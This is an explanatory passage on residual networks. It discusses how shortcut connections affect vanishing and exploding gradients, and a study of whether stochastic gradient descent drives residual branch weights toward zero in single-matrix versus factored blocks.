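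The claim is too strong. If every layer's Jacobian multiplies by 0.1, a shortcut helps, since it changes the factor over 100 layers from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1.1¹⁰⁰, about 14,000. But if every Jacobian is a rotation by 90°, disturbances keep their size without a shortcut and grow by a factor of √2 per layer with one. De and Smith found the same growth in unnormalised residual networks, where the variance doubles at every block. The proof also assumes that a shortcut always lowers a certain average, but in the first example the shortcut raises it. A shortcut protects against vanishing gradients, but preventing exploding gradients requires a small branch.

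### Does training shrink the branches to zero?

Kaiming He and colleagues motivated residual connections by arguing that if a block should do nothing, training can push its weights to zero. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, checked whether stochastic gradient descent does this. They trained the two-layer linear residual network (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x on targets equal to the input plus random noise. Zero weights are optimal, but so is any pair of layers that undo each other, such as doubling followed by halving.

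Without weight decay, training generally did not bring the weights to zero. When the noise was equally strong in every direction, the layers became approximately a rotation or reflection followed by its inverse. When it was uneven, the first layer stretched some directions more than others. A direction with 16 times the noise variance of another had twice the singular value. Weight decay pulled the layers towards the identity, but with uneven noise they did not quite reach it.

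The random part of the gradient explains this. All these solutions have the same expected loss, but stochastic gradient descent drifts along them towards places where the gradients of individual batches are small. In a network with one weight per layer, if the first layer's total weight 1 + W₁ is w, the second layer's is 1/w. The average squared gradient is then proportional to w² + 1/w², which is 4.25 at w = 2 and 2 at w = 1. It is also 2 at w = −1, and some runs ended there. Both corrections are then −2, which is far outside Hardt and Ma's near-identity region.

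Writing each correction as a product of two matrices, W = AB, reverses the result. As in the earlier blocks with two weight matrices, the gradients vanish when both matrices are zero, here for every batch, so the weights drift toward zero. Arditi and colleagues started both versions from the same nonzero corrections and measured how much the two blocks added to the signal, relative to the size of the input. After 800,000 steps with even noise, the total was 0.91 for the single-matrix version and 0.0016 for the factored one. With a ReLU in each block, the totals were 0.87 and 0.003.

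The factored network is attracted to the zero-weight critical point, which contradicts Hardt and Ma's conjecture for two-matrix blocks. Here that point is a global minimum, because the blocks should compute the identity. When a block should compute something else, the loss pushes the weights away from zero, and these experiments don't show whether this push is stronger than the attraction.

Arditi and colleagues used two blocks in 16 dimensions, fresh data at every step and a constant step size. They predict where training should settle but don't prove that it gets there, and some predictions were inaccurate when the inputs and the noise were uneven along different axes. The drift also needs noisy labels. If a network can fit every example exactly, the gradients vanish at every solution, so there is no drift towards a particular one.

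Real residual blocks have two or more weight layers, so they resemble the factored version. He and colleagues measured small corrections in such blocks in 2015, as this account would predict. But their networks also used batch normalisation and weight decay, and either could have produced the same result.
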